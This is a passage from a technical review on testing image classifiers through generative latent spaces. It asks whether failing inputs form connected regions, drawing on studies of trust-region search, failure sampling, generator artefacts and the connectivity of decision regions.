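The gain from the residual model may come more from even coverage of the space than from modelling the errors separately. The model uses the 50 held-out points, which are also the only queries spread evenly over the whole space. Adding the same points directly to the global surrogate might have helped about as much, but Gibson and colleagues did not report such a run.

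They also ran ATLAS with only one kind of trust region. The hit rate in the next table is the share of search queries that landed in the target set, again in 100 dimensions:

| Function | Boundary only: F1 | Boundary only: hit rate | Saturation only: F1 | Saturation only: hit rate | Both: F1 | Both: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 0.223 | 48% | 0.311 | 86% | 0.307 | 52% |
| Rastrigin | 0.255 | 2% | 0.011 | 91% | 0.273 | 50% |
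| Rosenbrock | 0.503 | 22% | 0.015 | 91% | 0.461 | 48% |

With saturation regions alone, about 90% of queries on Rosenbrock's function hit the target set, but the resulting model recognised less than 1% of the set because the queries had clustered where they gave little information about its boundary. Boundary regions alone mapped that function better than the combination did, but they found hardly any targets on Rastrigin's function, so a tester would have had few examples to examine. The combination never had the lowest F1 of the three, which is useful when the shape of the failure set is unknown.

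Searching the saturation regions does find more extreme targets. On Rosenbrock's function, a third of the targets the full method found scored higher than any of the 50,000 in the test set, and on Ackley's function a fifth did. Random draws almost never score this high, so the deep interior of the target set must have very little volume. Queries there can reveal the most severe failures but add little to recall, because nearly all of the target set lies close to its boundary.

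The benchmarks do not test whether ATLAS finds the right number of connected components. F1 measures how much the predicted and true sets overlap. A surrogate could join two components across a thin gap, or split one at a narrow passage, with almost no change in F1. When the surrogate misses more than half of the true set, the missing parts could also connect the pieces it found.

Real failures can also be much rarer than the benchmark's 5%. In the digit experiment, random codes caused a failure about once in 540 draws, 27 times less often. A calibration set of 112 codes would contain five or six targets on the benchmarks but usually no digit failures. The surrogate can still learn from codes that cause no failure, because a margin such as −0.5 shows how far a code was from causing one. But the residual model would have almost no direct evidence about the surrogate's errors inside the failure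 set. Gibson and colleagues nevertheless went on to use ATLAS on digit and photograph classifiers, where recall cannot be measured because the true set is unknown.

### Drawing samples from the failure set

Other methods sample from the failure set without modelling its boundary. The goal is to draw each failing code z with probability proportional to p(z), its probability under the generator's prior, so that the failures the generator is most likely to produce appear most often.

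Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, sample codes at which a classifier has a chosen confidence. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that accepts or rejects steps so that, in the long run, it visits each code in proportion to its weight. If only codes with exactly the right confidence had any weight, the walk would almost never find one. Booth and colleagues therefore give some weight to codes that come close. For a confidence of 1 in a certain class, the weight of a code is proportional to

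p(z) · exp(−(1 − q)² / (2 × 0.05²)),

where q is the classifier's confidence in that class. Apart from p(z), a code with q = 0.9 has 14% of the weight of one with q = 1.

To find misclassified digits, Booth and colleagues used a digit generator that excluded 8s and looked for images that the classifier would label 8. The classifier's average confidence in that label was 0.98 across the samples. The method also works with scenes described by a list of objects. In one scene containing only cubes and cylinders, a classifier was 97.1% confident that there was a sphere. When they removed a small red cylinder, the classifier's confidence fell to 0.1%.

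They stopped after 2,000 samples for digits, which takes about 40 minutes at their reported speed, because there is no general test for whether such a walk has covered everything. The walk might never cross the gap between two separate regions, because the classifier's confidence in the wrong class may fall to 0.5 there, which gives a weight of about 10⁻²² of the maximum. All the samples would then come from one region, and the failures would look connected even though they aren't. Booth and colleagues also found that the walk rarely succeeded with a GAN when they were looking for images with ambiguous classifications. They suspect that GANs may make latent space hard to explore in this way.

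Newer methods train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into samples by removing the noise step by step. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses one to generate disturbances, such as sensor errors, that make a vehicle or aircraft fail. According to the paper, optimisation methods tend to converge on a single failure.

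DiFS, the method developed by Delecki and colleagues, usually generates 10,000 disturbances per round and simulates each one. It then lowers its target to the safety level that a fixed share of the new samples, usually half, are at or below. The diffusion model trains on the samples closest to failure, and the process repeats until the target is failure itself. One test problem had two failure regions in separate corners of a plane, so its failures were known to be disconnected. The largest problem was an aircraft's collision-avoidance autopilot with 1,200 disturbance values. Delecki and colleagues report that DiFS represented complex sets of failures better than the earlier methods they tested.

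*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a simpler distribution to the worst cases found. One measure was coverage, roughly the share of known failures with a generated failure nearby. In one comparison, coverage was 0.90 for the diffusion model and 0.48 for the cross-entropy method.

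*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves how much such guidance can help in a simple case. Suppose failures occur only in a fraction δ of situations, where they have probability ε. Ordinary sampling finds a failure with probability δε, while a sampler that always starts in those situations finds one with probability ε. If δ is 1% and ε is 10%, the rate rises from one in a thousand to one in ten.

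DiFS needed 50,000 to 100,000 simulations per problem, about 80 to 150 times as many as ATLAS. Someone testing a small digit classifier on their own computer can easily run that many, but the number could be an obstacle for an outsider who has to pay for each query.

The two approaches also describe different parts of latent space. ATLAS weights every part of its search box equally, including the outer parts, which are almost never sampled under the prior. A sampler weighted by the prior mostly returns failures among the codes that a generator ordinarily uses. So even if both methods worked perfectly, they could give quite different pictures of the same classifier's failures.

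## The objection that the regions belong to the generator

Which codes fail depends on the generator as well as the classifier, so a sceptic can accept that failing codes form regions and still attribute those regions to the generator. The generator may be unable to produce some kinds of image, it may produce images that nobody can label, and its training may arrange the codes in ways unrelated to the classifier.

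### Failures that the generator cannot draw

Speth and colleagues also tried their method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Their variational autoencoder blurred every image it reconstructed, so they could not test a classifier on that dataset. They conclude that current variational autoencoders work poorly on images with many classes and fine detail. GANs can produce sharper images, but they warn that GANs are more prone to mode collapse, a training failure that greatly reduces the variety of the images.

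Even a generator that produces sharp images is limited by its training data. Speth and colleagues say that their method cannot find failure regions absent from these data, or faults involving a feature that the latent code doesn't represent. If no training photograph showed a traffic sign half covered in snow, the generator probably couldn't produce one. A search would then find no failures on such signs, however badly the classifier handled them.

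Rare kinds of image can also take up too little of the latent space. In *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces*, Kalinin (2026) analyses a simplified autoencoder with one typical image per class. In one calculation, a class with 5% of the data received only 0.2% of the prior. A thousand random draws would then contain about two images of that class instead of fifty, and a tester could easily miss a failure that affects only that class.

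These gaps undermine claims that a classifier has no failures of a certain kind, but a failure that someone has found and checked is still a failure. If the generator draws a clear 4 and the classifier labels it 9, the error is real whatever else the generator leaves out. Some of these errors may also be unlike those the classifier makes on its training data. Slack and colleagues compared each of ten images from their digit regions with the most similar training digit that the classifier got wrong, and the two sets showed different kinds of error.

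### Images without a clear label

A classifier can only fail on an image that has a true label, and some generated images don't have one. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the available labels. A valid image need not be realistic, since an odd-looking picture of a dog can still be recognisably a dog. They studied five tools that generate test images, using three classification tasks and 220 human assessors. Automated checks accepted 84% of the images as valid, but the valid images did not always have the label that the tool had assumed.

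*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) measures both problems by calculating the share of apparent failures that people find valid, and then the share of these that keep their original label. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of apparent failures that are real, so if both shares were 80%, only 64% would be real.

Automated checks are a weak answer to this objection. Riccio and Tonella found that the checks matched human judgments 78% of the time. The checks also reject images that a variational autoencoder, trained on the classifier's own training data, reconstructs badly. An image from a similar decoder might pass easily even if a person could not label it.

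The digit and house-number regions that Slack and colleagues found did pass a human check, but the people often disagreed. The table gives the average share of the five workers per image who chose the most common label, with its standard error:

| Data | Images in misclassification regions | Other labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 78.9% ± 5.4 | 87.2% ± 3.2 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 66.6% ± 8.4 | 83.2% ± 4.1 |

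The original table misprints the first figure as "78.9.3". A vote of three to two gives 60%, so many of the house-number labels must have been decided by narrow votes. Slack and colleagues conclude that images in the regions tend to be more ambiguous. The evidence for a difference is modest, because the gaps are about 1.3 and 1.8 times their combined standard errors.

Workers could answer "None of the above", and Slack and colleagues discarded those answers. If they discarded only the individual votes and kept the image, an image that most workers had rejected could still get a label from the one or two who guessed. For traffic signs, Slack and colleagues judged the clusters themselves because ordinary workers don't know all 43 types of sign, and they acknowledge that this was less rigorous.

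Gibson and colleagues used the class given to the generator as the true label and did not report asking people to confirm it. They describe their MNIST and CIFAR-10 failures as images with features of the intended class and few or no features of the wrong class. For ImageNet, they instead looked for patterns across all the images, "realistic or not", which implies that some were unrealistic. Many images that one classifier labelled as goldfish had orange colouring and flowing, fin-like shapes, but also petals or feathers. A person might not confidently give such an image its intended label, in which case it doesn't belong to the failure set.

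### Walls and holes between kinds of image

Ambiguous images may also occur in predictable places in latent space. A variational autoencoder's encoder turns each image into a small cloud of codes, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from any code in the cloud. Where the clouds of two different images overlap, a code could have come from either image. Kalinin shows that if training penalises squared pixel error, the decoder's best output for such a code is an average of the images, weighted by the probability that the code came from each.

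Suppose there are only two images, −a and +a, with equal frequency and one latent number z. If their clouds are normal distributions with centres at −m and +m and standard deviation s, the best decoder draws

a · tanh(z/ℓ), where ℓ = s²/m.

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, so codes far to the left give one image, codes far to the right give the other, and codes near zero give a blend. Kalinin uses the term "wall" for the zone where neither image has a probability above 90%. Here the wall is every code within 1.1ℓ of zero.

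For an ideally trained model, Kalinin finds that m² + s² = 1. If m = 0.95 and s = 0.32, for example, ℓ is about 0.11 and the wall runs from −0.12 to 0.12. Only about 0.4% of the encoder's codes lie in the wall, but about 9% of random draws from the prior do. A random search would therefore sample blends more than twenty times as often as they occur among the encoder's codes. The classifier's label has to change somewhere in the wall, where a person may not see either image clearly.

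The autoencoder that Slack and colleagues used has no class input, so it probably has walls between different digits. They note that some of the thin 6s the classifier labels as 1s do look like 1s. A region of such 6s could reflect a real weakness in the classifier, or it could be part of the wall between 6s and 1s. A wall would explain the lower agreement among the workers, but so would handwriting that is hard to read.

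Speth and colleagues point out, in favour of their design, that a class input should remove the walls between digits. But it doesn't remove walls between styles of the same digit. Some people write a 7 with a crossbar and others without, so a generator of 7s has to pass from one style to the other through faint or broken bars.

Kalinin also gives a bound that applies to GANs. Let H be the largest factor by which a generator stretches distances, Δ the distance between two families of images, and δ how far an image may be from a family and still count as a member. If the prior gives one family probability p and the images in between a probability of at most η, then

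H ≥ (Δ − 2δ) / (Φ⁻¹(p + η) − Φ⁻¹(p)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For two equally common families, keeping the in-between images to 10% requires an H of at least 4 times the gap Δ − 2δ, and keeping them to 1% requires about 40 times the gap. Making the walls thinner thus has a cost. The ball of failures that continuity guarantees around each failing code has a radius inversely proportional to H, so the guarantee becomes ten times weaker.

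Kalinin's exact results come from the simplified model. In a real autoencoder trained on images of 0s and 1s, stronger regularisation brought the two classes closer together, as the theory predicts, but the measured wall narrowed when it should have widened. Kalinin attributes this partly to measuring only the centres of the clouds. The experiment supports the existence of walls better than it supports the formula for their width.

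In *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Glazunov (2025) found that an autoencoder's encoder placed most images unlike the training data in "holes", areas of latent space that ordinary images leave empty. Adversarial examples tended to land there too, and Glazunov used this to build a detector for both kinds of image.

This finding supports the objection only indirectly. Glazunov encoded altered images, whereas a latent search decodes latent codes. An adversarial image may be encoded into a hole in the latent space because its pixel changes disrupt the encoding, and the image decoded from that code need not reproduce those changes or fool the classifier. Still, the finding is a reason to check whether the codes in a failure region lie near those of any real images.

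### Stretched latent spaces and different generators

Distances in latent space are partly arbitrary. Kalinin notes that one can stretch, rotate or shift an autoencoder's latent space without changing its reconstructions, if the last layer of the encoder and the first layer of the decoder compensate. These transformations can change the training penalty that keeps codes close to the prior, so training normally settles on one scale. But distances on that scale don't measure how different two images look. In Kalinin's model, the squared distance between two classes, measured in cloud widths, grows only with the logarithm of their dissimilarity.

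Stretching the latent space can change which failures are grouped together. Suppose four failing codes lie at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2). A clustering method that joins nearest neighbours will pair the first with the second and the third with the fourth. If the first coordinate is stretched by a factor of four, the codes move to (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 2). The method will now pair the first with the third and the second with the fourth, although the four images are the same. A ball of fixed radius would also contain different codes after the stretch, so a region defined by the share of failures in a ball can appear or disappear.

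Stretching the latent space doesn't change the number of connected components of failures. Stretching is continuous and reversible, so it turns every unbroken path of failures into another unbroken path, and reversing it restores the original. The same is true of uneven warping, as long as the warp doesn't tear the space or fold it onto itself and the search limits are warped the same way. Connectedness is therefore less arbitrary than clustering.

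The number of connected components still depends on the generator. In the earlier toy example with strokes of thickness z², the failing thicknesses from 1 to 4 came from two separate intervals of codes. A generator that draws thickness eᶻ can produce the same strokes, but its failing codes form a single interval, from 0 to about 1.39. The classifier and the failing images are the same in both cases.

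Even a single generator can have two latent spaces. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes StyleGAN, a GAN that turns a random code z into an intermediate code w and generates the image from w. The intermediate space separates image features better, which makes it attractive for testing. If several codes z map to the same w, one connected failure region in the intermediate space can correspond to several in the original space. A count of failure regions is therefore meaningful only for a specified latent space.

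Generators can also differ in the images that lie between two failures. One might turn a thin misclassified 4 into a thick one through other misclassified 4s. Another might pass through scribbles or well-formed 4s that the classifier gets right. If every path between the two failures did this, they would lie in separate components of the second generator's latent space, though they share a component in the first's.

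### Limits on the search

Human labelling identifies ambiguous and wrongly drawn images, at least among those that people look at. A tester could also require more than a bare majority, such as four votes out of five, which is closer to Riccio and Tonella's requirement that a person be confident. But labelling cannot reveal the classifier's failures on images that the generator cannot produce.

Another common precaution is to search only near the prior's mean. Results from Speth and colleagues suggest that the failure rate depends strongly on distance from the mean. Their traffic-sign classifier failed on 2% of codes drawn at random, without any search, when every coordinate was between −0.5 and 0.5. The rate was 8% for coordinates within ±1, 18% within ±1.5, and 33% within ±2. They note that codes far from the centre can decode into unrealistic images.

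The last two ranges give codes about as far from the centre as ordinary ones. Codes from a 16-dimensional normal prior typically lie about 4 from the centre, while codes drawn uniformly lie about 3.5 from it with a range of 1.5 and about 4.6 with a range of 2. If distance is the only thing that matters, the classifier would fail on roughly a quarter of the decoder's ordinary output, but it got only 11% of real test photographs wrong. Some of the excess may come from rare signs, which the random draws included as often as common ones, and the rest may well come from images the decoder generated badly.

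But a limit on distance does not exclude walls. In Kalinin's two-image example, the wall is centred on z = 0, the prior's mean and most probable code. Kalinin also trained autoencoders on rotated digits. The codes for 0s, 1s and 8s formed rings, and the codes at the centre of each ring decoded to a blurred average of all the rotations. A search that stayed close to the mean would have spent much of its time on these blurs.

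The number of faults found also depends on how the search is limited. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) compares two forms of truncation, the practice of keeping codes close to the average. One truncates random codes, while the other mixes codes and uses a binary search to choose the mixture. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, mixing found more faults than random truncation and produced images that were more varied and more often valid.

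A tester could instead avoid codes that the prior often produces but real images rarely encode to. Kalinin maps the ratio of these two densities for MNIST. Filtering by this ratio would remove many blends, but it might also remove real failures. Kalinin warns that rare kinds of image can lie inside a wall between two common kinds, so excluding every wall could exclude the unusual handwriting that a tester most wants to see.

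### A task whose true label can be computed

*When adversarial examples are excusable* avoids both bad drawings and human labels by using a task with a mathematical answer. The classifier has to decide whether the curve in an image crosses itself. The generator is a formula that needs no training. It takes 1,200 numbers, which set the heights, frequencies and phases of a sum of sine waves, and calculates 100 points along the curve. A geometry program joins the points with straight lines and checks for a crossing. The same points determine the image, which is 60 by 60 pixels. Every code therefore has a true label, even if a person would struggle to see it.

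The researchers trained a standard image classifier on 66 million different curves, and it labelled 98.75% of new ones correctly. They then attacked the classifier by following the slope of its error through latent space, up to a set distance, and recalculated the true label after each attack. At its most effective distance, this attack reduced accuracy only to 94.8%, whereas a barely visible attack on the pixels reduced it to 12.9%. Larger distances didn't make the latent-space attack more effective, because the true label changed more often and the curves could become easier to classify.

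Failures in latent space therefore exist even when the generator makes no mistakes. Most of them seem to be hard cases, though. The researchers estimated how far each code was from the nearest code with the opposite true label. They used a second classifier to guide the search so that the estimate would not share the first one's mistakes. About 53% of the ordinary errors were within 0.019 of such a code, compared with 6% of all test curves. Two random codes are about 60 apart, so a tiny change to the codes of these errors would have reversed the right answer. The errors found by the latent attack were typically a little farther from the true boundary than ordinary errors, but closer than most curves. A few were relatively far from it, so they can't be explained as hard cases.

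The result gives the sceptic some support, since even a faultless generator produced mostly borderline failures. But the classifier had unusually good training. When trained on 32,758 curves, close to the 39,209 photographs in the traffic-sign training set, it reached only 89.35% accuracy, and a classifier with that accuracy may have larger areas of failure far from the true boundary. The study also measured only how close failures are to that boundary, so they could form one thin layer along it or many separate patches.

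### Agreement between generators

If the regions came from the generator alone, replacing the classifier would not change them. The fault that Speth and colleagues planted is evidence against this extreme version of the objection, because the cluster near it appeared only for the faulty classifier, even though the decoder was the same. Song and colleagues' results are also evidence against it, because other classifiers correctly labelled most of the images that had fooled the one under attack.

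The opposite test keeps the classifier and replaces the generator. Gibson and colleagues, Slack and colleagues, and Speth and colleagues each used one generator per dataset, so their results don't show which regions would remain after such a change. The test would be simple to run on the curve task, because the researchers also built a second generator that makes curves from polynomials using only 14 numbers. The classifier trained on sine curves labelled 98.72% of these correctly. The researchers compared accuracy across the two generators but not the regions of failure.

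Failures from two generators have to be compared as images, because the generators' latent codes have no common scale. Suppose searches of a GAN and a separately trained autoencoder both found thin 6s that the classifier labels as 1s, and people confirmed that they are 6s. It would then be hard to attribute the failures to a boundary in one of the latent spaces. If only the GAN search found such images, a tester could pass them through the autoencoder. If a copy were faithful and still misclassified, it would show that the autoencoder search had missed a failure it could have reached. A poor copy would suggest that the autoencoder cannot generate such 6s.

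Agreement would be less convincing if both generators had learned from the same 60,000 digits, because they could share the same gaps and ambiguous examples. A tool that doesn't learn from images would be a better check. Riccio and Tonella describe one, DeepJanus, which represents a handwritten digit as a set of curves and moves their control points.

Showing that failures are connected takes less evidence than showing that they are separate. An unbroken path of confirmed failures in one generator's latent space is enough to show that the images along it are connected, whatever other generators produce. A gap between two groups of failures is much weaker evidence that they are separate, because another generator might produce the images that join them. If several very different generators all had the gap, it would more likely be due to the classifier, but they could still all lack the same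 connecting images.

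## What connected decision regions imply for failures

Several groups have looked for unbroken paths between images that a classifier gives the same label, and they have found one almost every time. But even if everything a classifier labels "ship" forms a single connected region, the images it wrongly labels "ship" may not, because the path between two of them may run through real ships or through images in which a person would recognise nothing.

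### Paths between images with the same label

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, asked whether deep networks create one large region per label or shatter it into many small ones. Their algorithm tries to build a path between two images, A and B, that have the same predicted label:

1. It takes the image M halfway between A and B. If M has a different label, the algorithm makes the smallest change to M that gives it the label of A and B.
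2. It classifies closely spaced points on the lines from A to M and from M to B. The spacing is about a ten-thousandth of the distance between A and B.
3. If any point has the wrong label, it repeats the procedure for A and M, and again for M and B.

They tested CaffeNet, an early classifier of ImageNet photographs, on 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds. An unaltered photograph was paired with another unaltered photograph, with an adversarial example, or with random noise altered to get the same label. The algorithm found a path for every pair. The paths had about ten intermediate points on average but were only 0.01% longer than a straight line. A path with a single bend in the middle would be that much longer if the bend were only 0.7% of the path's length away from the straight line.

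A year later, in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), the same researchers stated the result more cautiously, writing that the "evidence hints" at a continuous path. They acknowledged that the region's boundary could cross a path between two sampled points. Three other ImageNet networks gave similar results.

The regions are connected but not convex. A random point on the straight line between two photographs with the same label was in the region about 80% of the time, but a random blend of five or more photographs usually fell outside it. Fawzi and colleagues found a likely reason why points on these lines are usually in the region. In a small CIFAR-10 network, they identified the 200 directions in which the decision boundary curves most. Adversarial changes had 64% of their length in these directions and random changes had 25%, but the difference between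 two images had only 10%. Moving from one image towards another therefore mostly avoids the directions to which the network is most sensitive.

Every pair included an unaltered photograph, so a path between two failures may pass through an image the network classifies correctly. Suppose the network labels an altered goldfish and an altered teapot as pumas, and the algorithm joins each to the same photograph of a puma. The two paths together connect the goldfish to the teapot, but they go through a real puma. Some of the unaltered photographs were probably failures too, since the researchers chose them by predicted label. However, the researchers did not look for paths that stayed among failures.

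Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network to distinguish ships from planes in CIFAR-10. The network received 200 numbers summarising each image and labelled 84% of test images correctly. They then drew a straight line between every pair of correctly classified test ships. The network labelled every point on 89% of the lines "ship". Even the least connected ship had such lines to 220 others, and chains of these lines joined every pair of ships.

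Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that the "ship" region is star-shaped. A star-shaped region needs a central point from which straight lines to all other points stay inside the region, and they do not report finding one. Chains of straight lines are enough to show that the ships they tested are connected, but not that the region is star-shaped, because a chain can change direction at each ship.

The experiment left out planes that the network misclassified as ships. There should have been plenty of them, since the network got about 320 of the 2,000 test images wrong. Drawing the same lines between these planes would have been a first step in testing whether they form one connected group, although a person would also have had to check that the blends along each line still looked like planes.

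In *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, Gu and Borovykh (2023) allowed curved paths between two images of the same class. They started with evenly spaced points on the straight line between the images, then moved each point to lower the network's loss for that class, while a spring-like force kept the points from bunching together. With ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, they joined 19 of 25 CIFAR-10 pairs by straight lines and the other six by curved paths.

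With only 25 pairs, this is weaker evidence than the earlier results. Even if one pair in nine had no connecting path, a sample of this size would include no such pair about one time in twenty. Gu and Borovykh also found paths for all 25 pairs in the network's hidden layers, which they call latent spaces, although these hold the classifier's internal values, not the codes of an image generator. Gu and Borovykh leave whether misclassified points are connected as a question for further work.

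### Why a tiny detour is enough

The loss for a class rises much higher along a straight line from a real image to an adversarial example than along one between two real images. Vrabel and colleagues compared 5,000 pairs of each kind on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The loss peaked at 2.27 on average between two real images of the same class, and at 5.82 between a real image and an adversarial one. These values correspond to probabilities of about 10% and 0.3% for the class, so a typical line to an adversarial example leaves the class's decision region.

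Vrabel and colleagues get round such a barrier by adjusting the image at the peak until its loss is low, then drawing new lines through it. One adjustment was often enough to connect two real images. In their example of a revolver that the network labelled as a golf ball, new barriers appeared on both halves of the path, so they had to repeat the procedure. This difference between real and adversarial images is regular enough to help detect attacks. On CIFAR-10, a detector based largely on the loss along these lines recognised Carlini–Wagner attacks with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the best of five earlier methods.

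These barriers are compatible with the nearly straight paths that Fawzi and colleagues found, because a very small change to an image can alter its label. When Vrabel and colleagues adjusted a blend of two real images, they could hardly tell the result from the original blend. They note that this adjustment resembles the search for an adversarial example. The first step in Fawzi and colleagues' algorithm also resembles that search, since it makes the smallest change that gives the midpoint a chosen label.

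The connecting paths therefore depend partly on the weakness that produces adversarial examples. If a small change can give almost any image almost any label, an algorithm can repair almost any path between two images by adjusting the points where the label is wrong. We should expect regions that come so close to every image to be easy to connect.

Vrabel and colleagues go further and conjecture that images with the same predicted label are connected even in an untrained network. Their argument uses percolation theory, the study of when randomly chosen points join up. Suppose each point of a grid is open with a fixed probability, independently of the others. Above a critical probability, the open points form an infinite connected cluster. In high dimensions, the critical probability is roughly 1 divided by twice the number of dimensions, because each point has that many neighbours. For CIFAR-10's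 3,072 dimensions, it would be about one in 6,000, far below the one in ten points that each of the ten labels covers on average.

The same calculation does not show that failures in latent space are connected. With 32 dimensions, the critical probability is about one in 60, but the random search for mislabelled digits succeeded only once in 540 draws. The comparison is very rough, because neighbouring codes tend to fail together and real failures are not open points on a grid. Still, a label that covers a tenth of a space can easily form a connected region even if a rare kind of error does not.

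### A theorem for narrow networks

For some networks, connectedness is a matter of proof. As Beise and colleagues restate it, the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues applies to ordinary layered networks that meet three conditions:

- The layers never get wider from input to output, so none is wider than the input.
- Every weight matrix has full rank, meaning that no layer loses more dimensions than its width requires.
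- The activation function, which each layer applies to its values, is continuous, always increasing and able to reach every real number.

Every decision region of such a network is connected. This follows from working backwards from the output. The set of scores in which "ship" is highest is convex, and therefore connected. Undoing an activation function of this kind only stretches or squeezes the set, which cannot split it. Undoing a full-rank layer that narrows or keeps the width can only add directions in which the layer's output doesn't change, and this cannot split the set either. Repeating both steps for each layer gives a connected set of images.

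The theorem does not cover most modern image classifiers. The common ReLU activation replaces every negative number with zero, so it is not always increasing and cannot reach every value. The smoother activation in many transformers also has a lower limit. Some classifiers are also too wide. In its standard form, the digit classifier LeNet5 expands an image of 784 pixels to 4,704 values in its first layer. ResNet-50 expands 150,528 values to 802,816, and it also has connections that skip layers.

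Beise and colleagues proved a weaker result that covers ReLU. If no layer is wider than the input, every connected component of a decision region extends without limit. Such a network cannot have a "ship" region completely surrounded by other labels. It can still have several separate "ship" components, each reaching the edge of the permitted pixel range.

They tested this by training networks to separate a sphere from a larger one surrounding it. Only networks with layers wider than the input reached 100% accuracy. On MNIST, by contrast, networks much narrower than the 784-pixel input could label every training digit correctly, so a useful digit classifier can be narrow enough for these theorems to apply.

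Even when all three conditions hold, the paths connecting a region may pass outside the range of valid pixel values. The network that Beise and colleagues used to split a region inside a square also works with leaky ReLU, which satisfies the third condition because it multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. A region can therefore be connected across all real numbers but disconnected among the images that a screen can display.

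### Filling loops

A connected region can still have a hole. A ring is connected, but a loop around its hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. A connected region is called simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested image classifiers' decision regions for this property by trying to fill loops with surfaces.

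They take four images with the same predicted label and join them in a loop using Fawzi and colleagues' path algorithm. They stretch a four-sided patch across the loop by blending the four corner images, then classify a grid of points on it. If any point has a different label, they divide the patch into four smaller ones. If a new corner inside the loop has a different label, they change that image slightly to restore the shared label.

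A patch passes if every grid point has the right label, or if its four corners have the right label and lie within half a grey level of each other. This distance is the root mean square over all pixel values, weighted by colour channel. The loop counts as filled only if every patch passes within 14 rounds of subdivision.

Swaminathan and Akgün tested 1,000 loops, one for each ImageNet label, on each of six trained classifiers:

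| Classifier | Loops filled | Filled without subdivision | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

No loop needed more than ten rounds, but the amount of work varied greatly. It depended on the order of the images as well as the shape of the region. Reordering the same four images changed whether the loop needed subdivision for about one class in five.

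They also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100. An untrained network gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so they subtracted each label's average score to get more varied predictions. They filled all 2,000 loops for the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for the adjusted untrained ones. The other 643 loops reached the limit on subdivision, which doesn't prove that no surface fills them. Because the adjustment also changes the regions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

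To check that the method could detect a hole, they built an artificial region with a known one. Two of the region's 3,072 coordinates formed a ring, and the others could take any value. When the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, the method could not fill a loop around it. At a quarter of a grey level or less, the method missed the hole and accepted a surface filling the loop. It easily filled a loop that did not go around the hole at every hole size.

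The method can also miss small areas of another label on real classifiers. Swaminathan and Akgün reclassified 8,450 points on two finished Swin-T surfaces and found six with the wrong label. All six were inside patches that the method had accepted because their corners were close together.

Larger pockets of error could also go unnoticed. If a ball hangs in the middle of a room, a loop of string around it can still shrink to a point by sliding off the ball. A pillar from floor to ceiling would prevent this. The hole in the artificial region was like a pillar because it extended through all the other coordinates. A closed pocket of ships that the network labels as planes would be more like the ball, so the surrounding "ship" region could be simply connected with any number of such pockets inside it.

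### Dogs that a network calls geese

Most of the path experiments begin and end with ordinary images, or use small adversarial changes. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) instead followed a network's high-confidence region from an image of one class to an image that looks like another. For example, they gradually turned a goose into a dog while the network continued to label it "goose".

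At each step, the method finds the change that would turn the current image into the target photograph of a dog. It removes the part of this change that would most affect the network's confidence in "goose" and applies a fraction of the rest. A small correction then raises the confidence again. The method stops if confidence has fallen too far below its starting value.

For ResNet-50, the final images differed from their targets by a root-mean-square of 0.008, or about two of 256 grey levels. They look like dogs to a person, so classifying them as a goose is a failure. The straight line from the goose to each of these dogs stayed almost entirely within the goose region, with an average confidence of 0.96. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the method from about 1,000 source images, with five targets for each. They describe the result as star-like, with the source image at the centre and a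 limb reaching towards each target.

All the limbs meet at a correctly labelled goose, so a route along them from a mislabelled dog to a mislabelled meerkat passes through that goose. If correctly labelled geese were excluded, the two failures would need another route to connect them.

The triangles formed by a source image and two of its blind spots give some information about more direct routes. Balasubramanian and colleagues classified 66 evenly spaced points in each triangle, and the ordinary ResNet-50's average confidence was 0.56. Of the 66 points, 21 lie on the two limbs, where confidence is high. If those 21 averaged 0.96, the other 45 averaged about 0.37, so much of the area between two limbs seems to lie outside the region.

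The same calculation gives about 0.78 for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. In that network, the narrow parts of a decision region seem to be wider, and a straight line may often connect two failures without leaving the region. That line would still pass through an image that blends a dog and a meerkat, which may have no true label.

### A disc and a band

A two-dimensional example shows why connected decision regions do not guarantee connected failures. Suppose an image has two coordinates, x and y, and a classifier labels it "ship" whenever it lies in a disc of radius 3 around the origin. The real ships form a vertical band from x = −1 to x = 1. The disc meets stricter conditions than connectedness: the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it, and any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it.

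The failures are the parts of the disc to the left and right of the band. Any path from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) must cross the band, where the label "ship" is correct. The failures therefore form two separate regions, even though the classifier's "ship" region is connected.

The number of components depends on where the real ships lie:

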